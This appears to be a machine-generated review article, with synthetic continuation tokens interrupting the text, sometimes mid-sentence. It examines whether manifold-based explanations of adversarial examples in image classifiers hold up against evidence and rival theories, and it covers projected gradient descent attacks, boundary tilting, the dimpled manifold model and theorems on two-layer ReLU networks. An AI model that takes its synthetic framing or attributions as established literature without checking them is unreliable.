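# Testing explanations of adversarial examples: how manifold-based accounts fare against the data

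## Adversarial examples and the data manifold: the background

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed by a small amount so that a classifier gets it wrong, although the correct answer is still the same. Most of the research concerns images and neural networks, which are layered statistical models that learn to label images from many labelled examples. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence and changed its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

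A year earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. When they added enough random noise to handwritten digits to make them hard to read, about half were still classified correctly, whereas deliberately chosen changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Other models often misclassified digits altered to fool one model, at rates from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair, so the weakness is not specific to a single trained network.

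The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size. One family of explanations links the harmful directions to the shape of the data. On this view, natural images fill only a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images, and an adversarial change pushes the image off that surface. Testing this idea requires exact definitions of a "small" change, the "surface" and what it means to be "off" it.

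### What counts as an adversarial example

Treat an image as a list of n numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let f be the classifier, x an image that it labels correctly, and δ (delta) the adversarial perturbation, a second list of n numbers to add to the first. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use what is by now the usual definition. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

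- the size of the perturbation, written ‖δ‖, is at most a chosen limit ε (epsilon);
- the predicted class changes, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x);
- the true class stays the same.

In a targeted attack the second condition is stricter, and f(x + δ) must equal one particular wrong class.

No formula gives the true class of a photograph, so the third condition rests on an assumption. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) makes this assumption explicit by taking the correct label of an altered image to be the label of the original. The assumption is safe for changes nobody can see, but less safe for changes that follow the natural variation of the data, since a handwritten 4 can turn into a 9 through small, natural steps.

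Researchers mostly measure the size of a change δ in one of two ways. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the most common limit is ε = 8/255 in L∞. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also uses this limit. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels, so each value can move by at most eight levels. The two norms can disagree about which of two changes is larger. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the L∞ norm is only about 0.03, but the L2 norm is about 1.74. If a single value moves from 0 to 1, both norms are 1.

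Experimenters generally find such perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the standard attack. PGD uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label, and the gradient gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Starting at or near the original image, PGD changes the pixel values a little in the direction that raises the loss. If the perturbation then exceeds the size limit, PGD brings it back within the limit, a step called projection. It then repeats the process. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss lowers the negative of the loss.

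Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but pairs of the resulting perturbations pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. An image therefore has many adversarial perturbations, and a study that measures one per image samples only one of them.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation within ε. Researchers can only estimate an upper bound on it, because a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero. The main remedy is adversarial training, which feeds adversarial examples to the network while it learns. This helps a good deal but does not remove the problem. Mądry and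 colleagues used it to reach 46 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks in 2017, and an adversarially trained network from 2023 that Salvatore and colleagues examine reaches 71.07 per cent under several attacks.

### The image collections

Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets, which differ enormously in ambient dimension. The ambient dimension, n, is the number of coordinates that specify an image as a point in space.

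| Dataset | Contents | Values per image | Ambient dimension n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | Colour photographs, 1,000 classes | 224 × 224 × 3 (the usual size) | 150,528 |

MNIST is also unusual because its images are almost pure black and white, with each pixel standing for ink or no ink. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore thought it fair to expect a classifier to cope with changes spanning half the brightness scale, since people can still read the digits easily. Changes of that size would be obvious in a photograph. A "small" perturbation on MNIST can therefore be several times larger in L∞ size than one on CIFAR-10, which may matter when a result on digits fails to carry over to photographs.

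### The manifold hypothesis

Suppose a coffee cup on a turntable is photographed at CIFAR-10 resolution, and only the turntable's angle, the camera's distance and the lamp's brightness can vary. Each photograph is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, but these three settings determine it completely. As they vary, the photographs trace out a three-dimensional surface in that space. A manifold is a surface of this kind. It may curve, but any small enough patch of it is nearly flat, like the ground on a round Earth.

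Almost everything else in the space looks unlike a photograph of the cup. Choosing the 3,072 numbers at random gives coloured static. Even the midpoint between two photographs of the cup is usually not a photograph of it. Averaging a picture with the handle on the left and one with the handle on the right gives a double exposure with two faint handles, which no setting of the turntable produces. This happens because the surface is curved, so a straight line between two of its points usually leaves it. Points on the same surface also need not be close together. Szegedy and colleagues remark that views of one object from different angles lie relatively far apart in pixel space, although they share a label.

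The manifold hypothesis extends this picture to natural data in general. Under this hypothesis, images of a given kind lie on or near a manifold whose dimension k is far smaller than n. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the manifold. The codimension, n − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off it. For the cup, k is 3 and the codimension is 3,069.

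We have to estimate k from samples, because nobody can list the settings that generate all photographs of cats. Salvatore and colleagues applied two estimators to the natural images of single CIFAR-10 classes and got about 10 from one and about 20 from the other. The first counts directions with substantial variance and the second counts degrees of freedom, so some disagreement is unsurprising. For ImageNet classes, the first estimator gave about 20. If these figures are even roughly right, the codimension is around 3,050 for CIFAR-10 and 150,500 for ImageNet, and nearly every direction leads off the manifold.

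The words "or near" in the hypothesis matter because real cameras add sensor noise. This noise has a component in every direction, so photographs scatter slightly around any thin surface drawn through them. Different classes may also lie on separate surfaces with different dimensions. An experimenter measuring distance from "the" data manifold has to decide how to handle both the noise and the possibility of separate surfaces.

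### Splitting a perturbation in two

At any point x on a manifold, k independent directions run along the surface. Together they span the tangent space, the flat approximation to the manifold at x. The remaining n − k directions are perpendicular to it. Every perturbation splits in exactly one way into a part along the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it:

δ = δ∥ + δ⊥

Projecting δ onto the tangent space gives the on-manifold part, δ∥, and the remainder is the off-manifold part, δ⊥. In the cup example, the pixel change caused by turning the turntable slightly is an on-manifold perturbation. A faint speckle that no turntable, camera or lamp setting could produce is off-manifold. The two parts are orthogonal, so ‖δ‖² = ‖δ∥‖² + ‖δ⊥‖² in the L2 norm, and we can calculate what share of a perturbation's squared length lies off the manifold. This identity doesn't hold for the L∞ norm, so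 L2 is the natural measure for the split even when the attack was limited in L∞.

As a three-dimensional example, suppose the manifold is the surface of a ball of radius 1 centred at the origin, so that n = 3, k = 2 and the codimension is 1. At the top of the ball, x = (0, 0, 1), the tangent space is horizontal. The perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, 0.4), which has length 0.5, therefore has an on-manifold part of (0.3, 0, 0) and an off-manifold part of (0, 0, 0.4). Their squared lengths are 0.09 and 0.16 out of a total of 0.25, so 36 per cent of the perturbation's squared length is tangent to the manifold and 64 per cent is perpendicular to it.

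Because the surface is curved, adding only the on-manifold part to x gives a point slightly off the surface. That point, (0.3, 0, 1), is about 1.044 from the centre, or 0.044 above the surface. With a step one-tenth as long, the gap shrinks about a hundredfold, to 0.00045. A perturbation along the tangent space therefore keeps the input only approximately on the manifold, and the approximation is good only while the step is short compared with the scale on which the surface bends. How short the step must be for photographs is an empirical question.

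A perturbation in a random direction also has a part along the manifold and a part off it. On average, the part along the manifold accounts for k/n of the squared length. That fraction is two-thirds for the ball, but only 20/3,072, or 0.65 per cent, for a CIFAR-10 class with k = 20. Random noise is therefore more than 99 per cent off-manifold, so showing that adversarial perturbations are mostly off-manifold would not distinguish them from noise. PGD uses only the network's gradients and the size limit, not the data manifold. If its perturbations are more off-manifold than noise is, the difference must come from what the network learned.

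### The manifold explanations and their rivals

Manifold explanations start from the large codimension of the data manifold. Training images constrain a network's output along the manifold but barely constrain it in the thousands of directions leading off it, so a short step in one of those directions can change the label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested something close to this when they compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, because they work well on natural data but fail at points of low probability. The dimpled manifold model, a more specific version, adds that training draws the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label switches, close to the data manifold.

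Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples mainly to models being too linear. In a linear model, shifting every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by ε times the number of input values times the average size of a weight, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. At the same ε and average weight, the effect is 192 times as large for an ImageNet image as for an MNIST digit.

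Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to ordinary classification errors. If a classifier gets even a tiny fraction of inputs wrong, almost every correctly classified point on a high-dimensional data manifold can lie close to an error, and that error can also be on the manifold. Ford and colleagues give a numerical example for noise around a single image. If a linear model misclassifies 1 per cent of the noisy versions of a CIFAR-10 image, at a typical distance of 5.54 from the original, it must also misclassify a point at distance 0.23.

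*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the data. Natural images contain non-robust features, patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them.

The newest of these proposals attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the internal directions for different features overlap. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once until the interference changes the output. Gorton and Lewis (2025) develop this suggestion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Stevinson and colleagues argue for the same mechanism.

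These explanations are less exclusive than their titles imply. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and Ilyas and colleagues concede in a footnote that other causes may operate alongside non-robust features. Evidence for one account is therefore not necessarily evidence against the manifold accounts, which makes testing harder, because a useful experiment has to target a point on which their predictions differ. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that no explanation was generally accepted. Salvatore and colleagues reported the same in 2026 and proposed their own.

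## What the manifold explanations predict, and what would count against them

Three accounts are usually called manifold explanations: low-probability pockets, boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model. They differ on how the classifier behaves in the space around the data, so an experiment can count against one but not the others.

### Low-probability pockets

Szegedy and colleagues gave the earliest account in only a few sentences. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit, and compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, misclassified inputs could be too rare to turn up in a test set and still lie next to every test image. They offered this only as a possible explanation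 and said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier that behaves this way. It labels a number by its sign, but swaps the labels for rational numbers. It is always right on randomly drawn numbers, yet every number has misclassified neighbours arbitrarily close to it. They object that nobody has explained why training would give a network such a strange rule.

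It is also unclear whether the pockets account is about the data manifold. Szegedy and colleagues placed the pockets in "the manifold represented by the network". *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) places them in the data manifold, while *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) cites the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues for the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. The pockets account predicts that misclassified inputs are rare and close to every image, but it makes no clear prediction about whether they lie on or off the data manifold.

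### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation doesn't rely on pockets. The decision boundary crosses the data manifold where the classes meet, but it also extends into the empty space outside the manifold, where it can tilt. If it tilts far enough toward the manifold, it passes close to the data without misclassifying any of it.

In the simplest case, n = 2 and k = 1. Every image lies on a horizontal line, with one class centred at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0). A vertical boundary through the origin separates the classes, and each class mean is at distance 1 from it. Rotating the boundary 80 degrees about the origin changes no image's label, because the boundary still crosses the data line at the origin, but it reduces the distance from each mean to 0.17. At 89 degrees the distance is 0.017. At both angles, the shortest path from a mean to the boundary is almost perpendicular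 to the data line.

Tanay and Griffin generalise this angle to any linear classifier. Their reference point is the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean is closer. The deviation angle is the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest centroid classifier. To measure the strength of adversarial examples, they reflect the mean i of one class through the boundary, giving a mirror image m(i), and compare the result with the mean j of the other class:

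strength = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

The strength is zero if the reflection lands on the other mean, and it approaches 90 degrees as the boundary approaches i. When the boundary passes close to the midpoint between the two means, the strength equals the deviation angle.

Real data vary at least slightly in every direction, so tilting the boundary changes how some points are classified, but the share can be tiny. In one example, the variance is 1 along one direction and a millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2 per cent of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

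Training sometimes tilts the boundary because a low-variance direction helps to separate the classes, in which case the tilt improves accuracy but also produces adversarial examples. Any further tilting only fits chance patterns in the training set. Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest adversarial examples to this overfitting and argue that regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions, can prevent them. With very heavy regularisation, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that maximises the gap between two classes) converges to the nearest centroid classifier.

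The mathematics covers only linear classifiers and extends to deep networks only by analogy, but it still suggests tests. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. If so, adversarial examples made against an adversarially trained network should stay closer to the image manifold than those made against an ordinary one.

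### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer a reason why training would bring a deep network's decision boundary close to the data. In a simple example, the images lie on a flat sheet at mid-height in a cube (n = 3, k = 2), with clusters of cat and guacamole pictures scattered across it. In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary lies almost flat along the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, whereas people usually imagine it as a vertical wall winding between the clusters.

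Training gets it there in two phases:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its boundary starts in a random position. Suppose that it passes well above the sheet in some region. Every picture there then counts as guacamole. The guacamole pictures are already correct, so training changes little on their account, while the misclassified cats cause it to push the boundary down.
2. Where the boundary starts well below the sheet, the guacamole pictures cause the opposite push. Over the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) the boundary comes close to the sheet wherever there are training images. This is the clinging phase.
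3. The boundary then bends slightly, down under each cluster of cats and up over each cluster of guacamole. This is the dimpling phase. The dimples are shallow, so the average distance from the images to the boundary hardly changes.

Shamir and colleagues argue that dimples are easier for a network to form than a wall. A wall that detours around one cluster may get in the way of another, whereas dimples at separate clusters don't interfere. The network can also make its output change very steeply in the perpendicular direction, so that a shallow dimple is enough to give a confident answer. But then a tiny step in that direction reverses the answer. They present this argument as an intuition about training.

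The model can be used to explain several puzzles. A cat picture can have a picture that the network classifies as guacamole right beside it because a short step down from the sheet crosses the boundary into a region that contains no natural images of guacamole. Perturbations for different images have similar L2 lengths because the boundary runs roughly parallel to the sheet. Adversarial training reduces accuracy because it forces the network to make deeper dimples, and a boundary with sharper bends may miss small clusters. People resist adversarial examples, on this account, because human vision has learned the manifold of natural images and in effect projects what it sees back onto it. Shamir and colleagues also apply the model to the finding that networks can learn from perturbed images with wrong labels. They leave open why a perturbation made for one network often works on another.

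According to the main text, a perturbation looks like noise, and not like guacamole, because it is perpendicular to the direction in which guacamole pictures lie. An appendix gives a different reason. L∞ attacks scale the change at every pixel to the same size, which makes the result look random, while L2 perturbations follow the outline of the object. The noisy appearance therefore depends a good deal on the choice of attack, which makes the main text's explanation weaker than it looks.

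The 2021 text lists three testable claims: natural images lie on a manifold whose dimension k is far smaller than the input dimension n, decision boundaries pass very close to that manifold, and the gradient of the network's confidence is large and roughly perpendicular to it. The 2022 revision lists two, including perpendicularity. The shorter list loses little, because perpendicularity is the only one of the three claims that Shamir and colleagues set out to measure. They treat the manifold's existence as common knowledge. They also say that a nearby boundary is equivalent to almost every natural image having an adversarial example close by, which everyone already accepts. That is the fact to be explained, so it can't favour the dimpled manifold model over a rival.

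### Five claims that need separate tests

Discussions of "the manifold explanation" often run five claims together.

- **Location.** Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.
- **Direction.** Perturbations avoid the manifold more than random directions do.
- **Cause.** Keeping the input on the manifold makes the errors disappear.
- **Dimension.** Vulnerability grows with the codimension.
- **Training.** The boundary first clings to the manifold and then forms dimples.

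The location claim does not establish the direction claim, because images with random noise added also lie off the manifold. The direction claim does not establish the causal claim either, because a network's nearest errors could lie off the manifold while others lie on it, only slightly further away. Blocking every off-manifold step would then leave the network nearly as fragile as before.

The accounts also differ in their claims. Boundary tilting implies that strong adversarial perturbations follow directions of low variance, but it needs only one such direction, so it does not imply that vulnerability keeps growing as codimension rises. The dimpled manifold model relies on all five claims. Shamir and colleagues call nearby adversarial examples a natural consequence of the mismatch between k and n, and their explanation of human vision assumes that projecting onto the manifold removes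 the error.

Most of the rival papers don't discuss codimension, so the last column of the table shows what their proposed mechanisms imply about it. "Ordinary errors" refers to Gilmer and colleagues' account.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it | What rivals predict |
|---|---|---|
| Location | On data with a known manifold, unrestricted attacks mostly find inputs that lie on it | Ordinary errors: the nearest mistake can lie on the manifold. Linearity: nothing beyond what holds for random noise |
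| Direction | The on-manifold share of a perturbation's squared length is k/n or higher | Non-robust features: probably above k/n, because these patterns vary across natural images. Linearity: depends on the learned weights |
| Cause | Attacks confined to the manifold still succeed with perturbations about as small | Ordinary errors: they still succeed unless test error is zero. Non-robust features: they succeed wherever natural variation includes such patterns |
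| Dimension | Raising n, with k and the task fixed, does not shrink the smallest adversarial perturbation relative to the distance between classes | Linearity: under an L∞ limit, vulnerability grows with n whatever k is. Ordinary errors: it can grow with k even at low codimension. Superposition: it depends on how many features share the network's internal dimensions |
| Training | The boundary does not approach the training images in early epochs, or it cuts steeply across the manifold | No rival predicts two phases. Non-robust features: the boundary may still come closer as the network learns fragile patterns |

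Shamir and colleagues report that the average distance to the boundary falls early in training on CIFAR-10 and then levels off, as clinging and dimpling would require. But a network that gradually learns non-robust features could produce the same curve, so the refuting observation in the training row needs to be chosen carefully. The slope at which the boundary meets the manifold would distinguish the two explanations better than the distance does.

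Tanay and Griffin's criticism of the linear explanation also includes two early cases that bear on the dimension claim. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at the original 28 × 28 pixels and again after enlarging the digits to 200 × 200, which raises n from 784 to 40,000. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Making them misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the original images and 31 for the enlarged ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that many small changes add up in high dimensions, but Tanay and Griffin point out that the classifier's original score adds up over the same pixels, so the ratio of the change to the original score stays constant.

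In their other case, each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. Each class therefore varies in 5,000 directions and stays fixed in the other 5,000. Yet a linear classifier trained on 5,000 images per class learned to weight all the pixels in the right half evenly. To change its output, an attacker has to visibly turn black to grey and then to white.

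Neither case refutes the dimension claim for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin added a little noise to every pixel of the digits, which gives the data some variance in all directions and so may have limited tilting. But together the cases show that directions in which the data hardly vary are harmless if training does not use them. Any version of the dimension claim worth testing must therefore explain how the network comes to depend on those directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) credits two theoretical papers from the same year with establishing a link between the dimension gap and vulnerability.

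### Why a failed prediction rarely settles the matter

Shamir and colleagues concede that there is no known way to find the exact form of the manifold of natural images. They approximate it with the set of possible reconstructions from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it. The experimenter chooses k, and for CIFAR-10 they chose 128, several times the estimates of 10 to 20 that Salvatore and colleagues obtained. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions lie an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the originals, while the basic attack could move an image by at most 0.5. Critics and defenders of manifold explanations can therefore equally blame the approximation for results that go against them.

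Published disagreements already show this problem. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* approximates on-manifold attacks in two ways and finds that they succeed more often than off-manifold attacks. Shamir and colleagues find that on-manifold attacks need perturbations several times larger. These results need not conflict, because the teams approximated the manifold differently and used different measures of success. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) avoids the problem by generating synthetic images, so the generating process determines what counts as on-manifold.

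Even the definition of an on-manifold direction varies between papers. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* classifies directions by how much the data vary along them, whereas earlier work classified them by how useful they are for the task. A faint pattern that reliably marks one class would be off-manifold by variance but on-manifold by usefulness. It would also be a good candidate for a non-robust feature.

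Definitions can also protect the location claim from counterexamples. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) acknowledges that on-manifold adversarial examples exist, but follows earlier work in treating them as simple generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new data. The distinction may be sensible, but if every on-manifold case counts as an ordinary error, "adversarial examples lie off the manifold" becomes true by definition. Defenders of the dimpled manifold model can defend the direction claim in a similar way. When perturbations on MNIST were found to point away from the estimated manifold less than random directions do, Shamir and colleagues suggested that the digits are simple enough for a linear classifier, in which case their model predicts no dimples. The suggestion is reasonable, but it came after the result, so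 it needs its own test on datasets ranked in advance by how well a linear classifier handles them.

Several theories also predict the same observations. Almost all predict a boundary close to natural images, and adversarial training could help by removing tilt, deepening dimples or discouraging non-robust features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructs adversarial examples that reflect faults in the classifier rather than any property of the data distribution. A perturbation that carries no information about its target class would fit Nakkiran's account and an off-manifold account equally well.

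Shamir and colleagues say that their dimpled manifold model does not necessarily contradict the non-robust-feature account of Ilyas and colleagues, and in the revised version of their paper they call the two complementary. They may well be right, since a network could keep its decision boundary close to the manifold and also use fragile patterns. But evidence for non-robust features then no longer counts against the dimpled manifold model. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still lists linearity, a boundary close to the manifold, dimples and non-robust features as answers to the open question of why adversarial examples exist.

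### Controlled tests of other causes

Li and colleagues run a more direct test. They change one suspected cause, keep the rest of the set-up as similar as they can, and compare accuracy and confidence under attack. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. They chose a weak attack because a strong one might defeat every network and hide the differences between them.

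To test the linearity explanation, Li and colleagues trained the same small network on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. If large weights magnify perturbations, a stronger penalty should make the network more robust. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the perturbation size ε grew, so the researchers drew no conclusion about accuracy. But the networks differed clearly in their confidence on the attacked images. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity contributes to confident mistakes, but they had no proof that it causes the mistakes.

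A standard classifier gives probabilities that sum to 1 and has no "don't know" option, so ruling out one class raises the others. In the next experiment, Li and colleagues replaced these probabilities with independent scores for each class. Confidence under attack fell, as they had predicted. Without the sum-to-1 constraint, accuracy fell less for ε below about 0.1 but more for larger ε.

They then removed both suspected causes at once by replacing the final layer with one that compares the input's features with learned patterns and applies no linear weights. At high attack strengths, accuracy settled at a clearly higher level than with the ordinary layer. This is their best evidence that linearity and the output constraint work together, but the result is hard to interpret because the attack took only one step. Changing the last layer can also make the gradient less informative, so such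 an attack may fail on a network that a better attack method would still defeat.

Two experiments changed the training data. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues removed the images that ten shallow networks all consistently got wrong. Compared with removing the same number at random, this raised accuracy under attack and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. They had suspected that networks build fragile "bridges" through the input space to reach such images, though they admit this evidence is indirect. On MNIST, networks trained on more digit classes were less robust, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000.

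The most ambitious experiment varied the geometry of the classes. Li and colleagues predicted that robustness rises with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. They built three datasets with 11 classes each and trained the same kind of network on all three:

- **Style classes** contain the same photographs under different editing presets, so images in different classes are often closer together than images in the same class.
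- **Content classes** are 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
- **Band classes** contain random pixels, with each class confined to its own narrow range of brightness, so the classes are far apart.

Robustness followed the predicted order, lowest for style and highest for bands. When Li and colleagues let the brightness bands overlap, robustness fell. They stress that a causal claim needs changes in both directions, because a defence may improve robustness for some reason other than the one its inventors give. An experimenter should therefore also strengthen the suspected cause and check that robustness drops. They conclude from all six experiments that geometry is the more direct cause, while linearity and the output constraint mainly magnify the effect, especially on confidence.

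None of these experiments was designed to vary the codimension, but the geometry experiment does. Every pixel in a band class varies independently, so the class fills a small region of the full input space and its codimension is zero. The dimension claim would therefore also predict that the band classes are the most robust. It gives no obvious reason why the content classes should be more robust than the style classes, since both consist of photographs, so Li and colleagues' distance ratio explains more of the result. Separating the two causes would require varying the codimension while holding the distances between and within classes fixed, which requires data whose manifold is known in advance.

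## Proofs and small networks: why low-dimensional data could leave a classifier fragile

In a proof or a toy experiment, the researcher chooses the data manifold, so its shape and dimension are known. The simplest choice is a linear subspace, which is a flat manifold through the origin. Even a linear classifier can become fragile on such data, and the reason takes a few lines to derive.

### Leftover weights in a linear classifier

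A linear classifier multiplies each value of an image x by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, w · x, and predicts a class from the score's sign. Training adjusts the weights w by gradient descent on the loss L. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 for the training images xᵢ, the gradient is

Σ L′(yᵢ w · xᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ

where L′ is the slope of the loss. Each term is a training image multiplied by a number. If all the training images lie in a subspace, their sum does too, so training never changes the part of w that is perpendicular to the subspace. That part keeps its random starting values. Its product with any image in the subspace is zero, so it doesn't affect test accuracy either.

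An attacker can still exploit these leftover weights. The L2 distance from x to the decision boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖, and the leftover weights increase the denominator without increasing the numerator.

Suppose that n = 784, as for MNIST, that k = 16, that the on-manifold part of w has norm 1, and that an image has a score of 1. If the 768 off-manifold weights were all zero, the boundary would be at distance 1 from the image. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, their norm is about 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8, and the distance falls to 1/√(1² + 2.8²) ≈ 0.34. An attack confined to the manifold still needs a perturbation of length 1, while one confined to off-manifold directions needs a length of only 0.36.

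The nearest error lies in the direction of w, so about 88 per cent of the perturbation's squared length is off-manifold, compared with 98 per cent for random noise. The share is lower because training has enlarged the on-manifold weights and left the others random. The mechanism supports the location claim but, at least in this simple form, counts against the direction claim.

Smaller starting weights remove most of the problem. With a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the distance is 0.96. Weight decay also helps, because it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. The training images keep pushing the on-manifold weights back up, but nothing does this for the leftover ones. If the factor is 0.999 and the on-manifold norm stays at 1, the distance is 0.70 after 1,000 steps and almost exactly 1 after 5,000.

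### Two-layer networks

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends this argument to a network with m hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger (a "ReLU"). The network adds up these outputs with weights of +1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the first layer. The data must lie exactly in a linear subspace of dimension k, but there can be any number of points in any arrangement within it.

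The off-subspace weights of every neuron again keep their starting values. The first theorem concerns the gradient of the score with respect to the image. At any point of the subspace, the off-subspace part of this gradient has length at least

√( a(n − k) / 2mn )

where a is the number of neurons with a non-negative input at that point. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−(n−k)/16) over the random starting weights. With half the neurons active, n = 784 and k = 16, the slope is at least 0.49.

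A steep slope doesn't guarantee a nearby error, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. The second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation. For an image with a positive score, it adds up the leftover weights of all neurons that lower the score and subtracts those of all neurons that raise it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a step in this direction increases the input to every neuron of the first group without increasing the input to any of the second. The label flips at a length of at most

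8√2 · |score| · (m/b) · √( n/(n − k) )

where b is the number of active neurons that push the score toward the other class. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every image.

The second theorem applies only to small networks. It requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²n), which limits the network to three hidden neurons when the codimension is 768, and to about 200 at ImageNet's usual image size. Melamed and colleagues attribute this requirement to their method of proof. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. With a score of 1 and a quarter of the neurons counting toward b, it is about 46, but two 784-pixel images can be at most 28 apart. The theorem is therefore much more informative about how the perturbation scales than about its actual size.

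That scaling gives only limited support to the dimension claim. The dimensions enter through √(n/(n − k)), which for n = 784 falls from 1.41 at k = 392 to 1.01 at k = 16. Raising n further at k = 16 changes almost nothing, because standard initialisation shrinks the starting weights as n grows and so keeps the total length of the leftover weights close to 1. Melamed and colleagues compare the perturbation with the length of the image, which grows like √n if every pixel has an ordinary brightness. By that measure, vulnerability does keep growing with n.

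Real images also don't meet the main assumption exactly. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions capture 90 per cent of the variance of CIFAR-10, and 216 capture 95 per cent. The images vary slightly in the remaining directions, so training can change the weights in those directions. Melamed and colleagues also state that it is an open problem whether the result extends to curved manifolds.

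### Watching the boundary cling and dimple

In two or three dimensions, one can plot the decision boundary. Shamir and colleagues did this for two datasets, one with two classes of points on the diagonal of a square and the other with points in a chessboard pattern on a flat sheet in a cube. Their network had one hidden layer of 4,000 neurons, and its output weights stayed at random values of +1 or −1. They trained it for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.01.

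In both cases the decision boundary moved very close to the data in the first few epochs and then bent gently around the points of each class. By the end of training, the gradients at the training points were nearly perpendicular to the line or sheet. Shamir and colleagues also trained a second network on adversarial examples, starting from the same weights, and its dimples were deeper, as the dimpled manifold model predicts.

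These plots are the most direct evidence for the two phases, but the set-up makes those phases more likely to appear. At a width of 4,000, output weights of ±1 are 63 times larger than the ±1/√m in the theorems, so the network starts with a steep slope in every direction, including the perpendicular one. The weight decay removes that slope slowly, because it shrinks the weights by only 0.02 per cent per step and would take about 3,500 steps to halve them.

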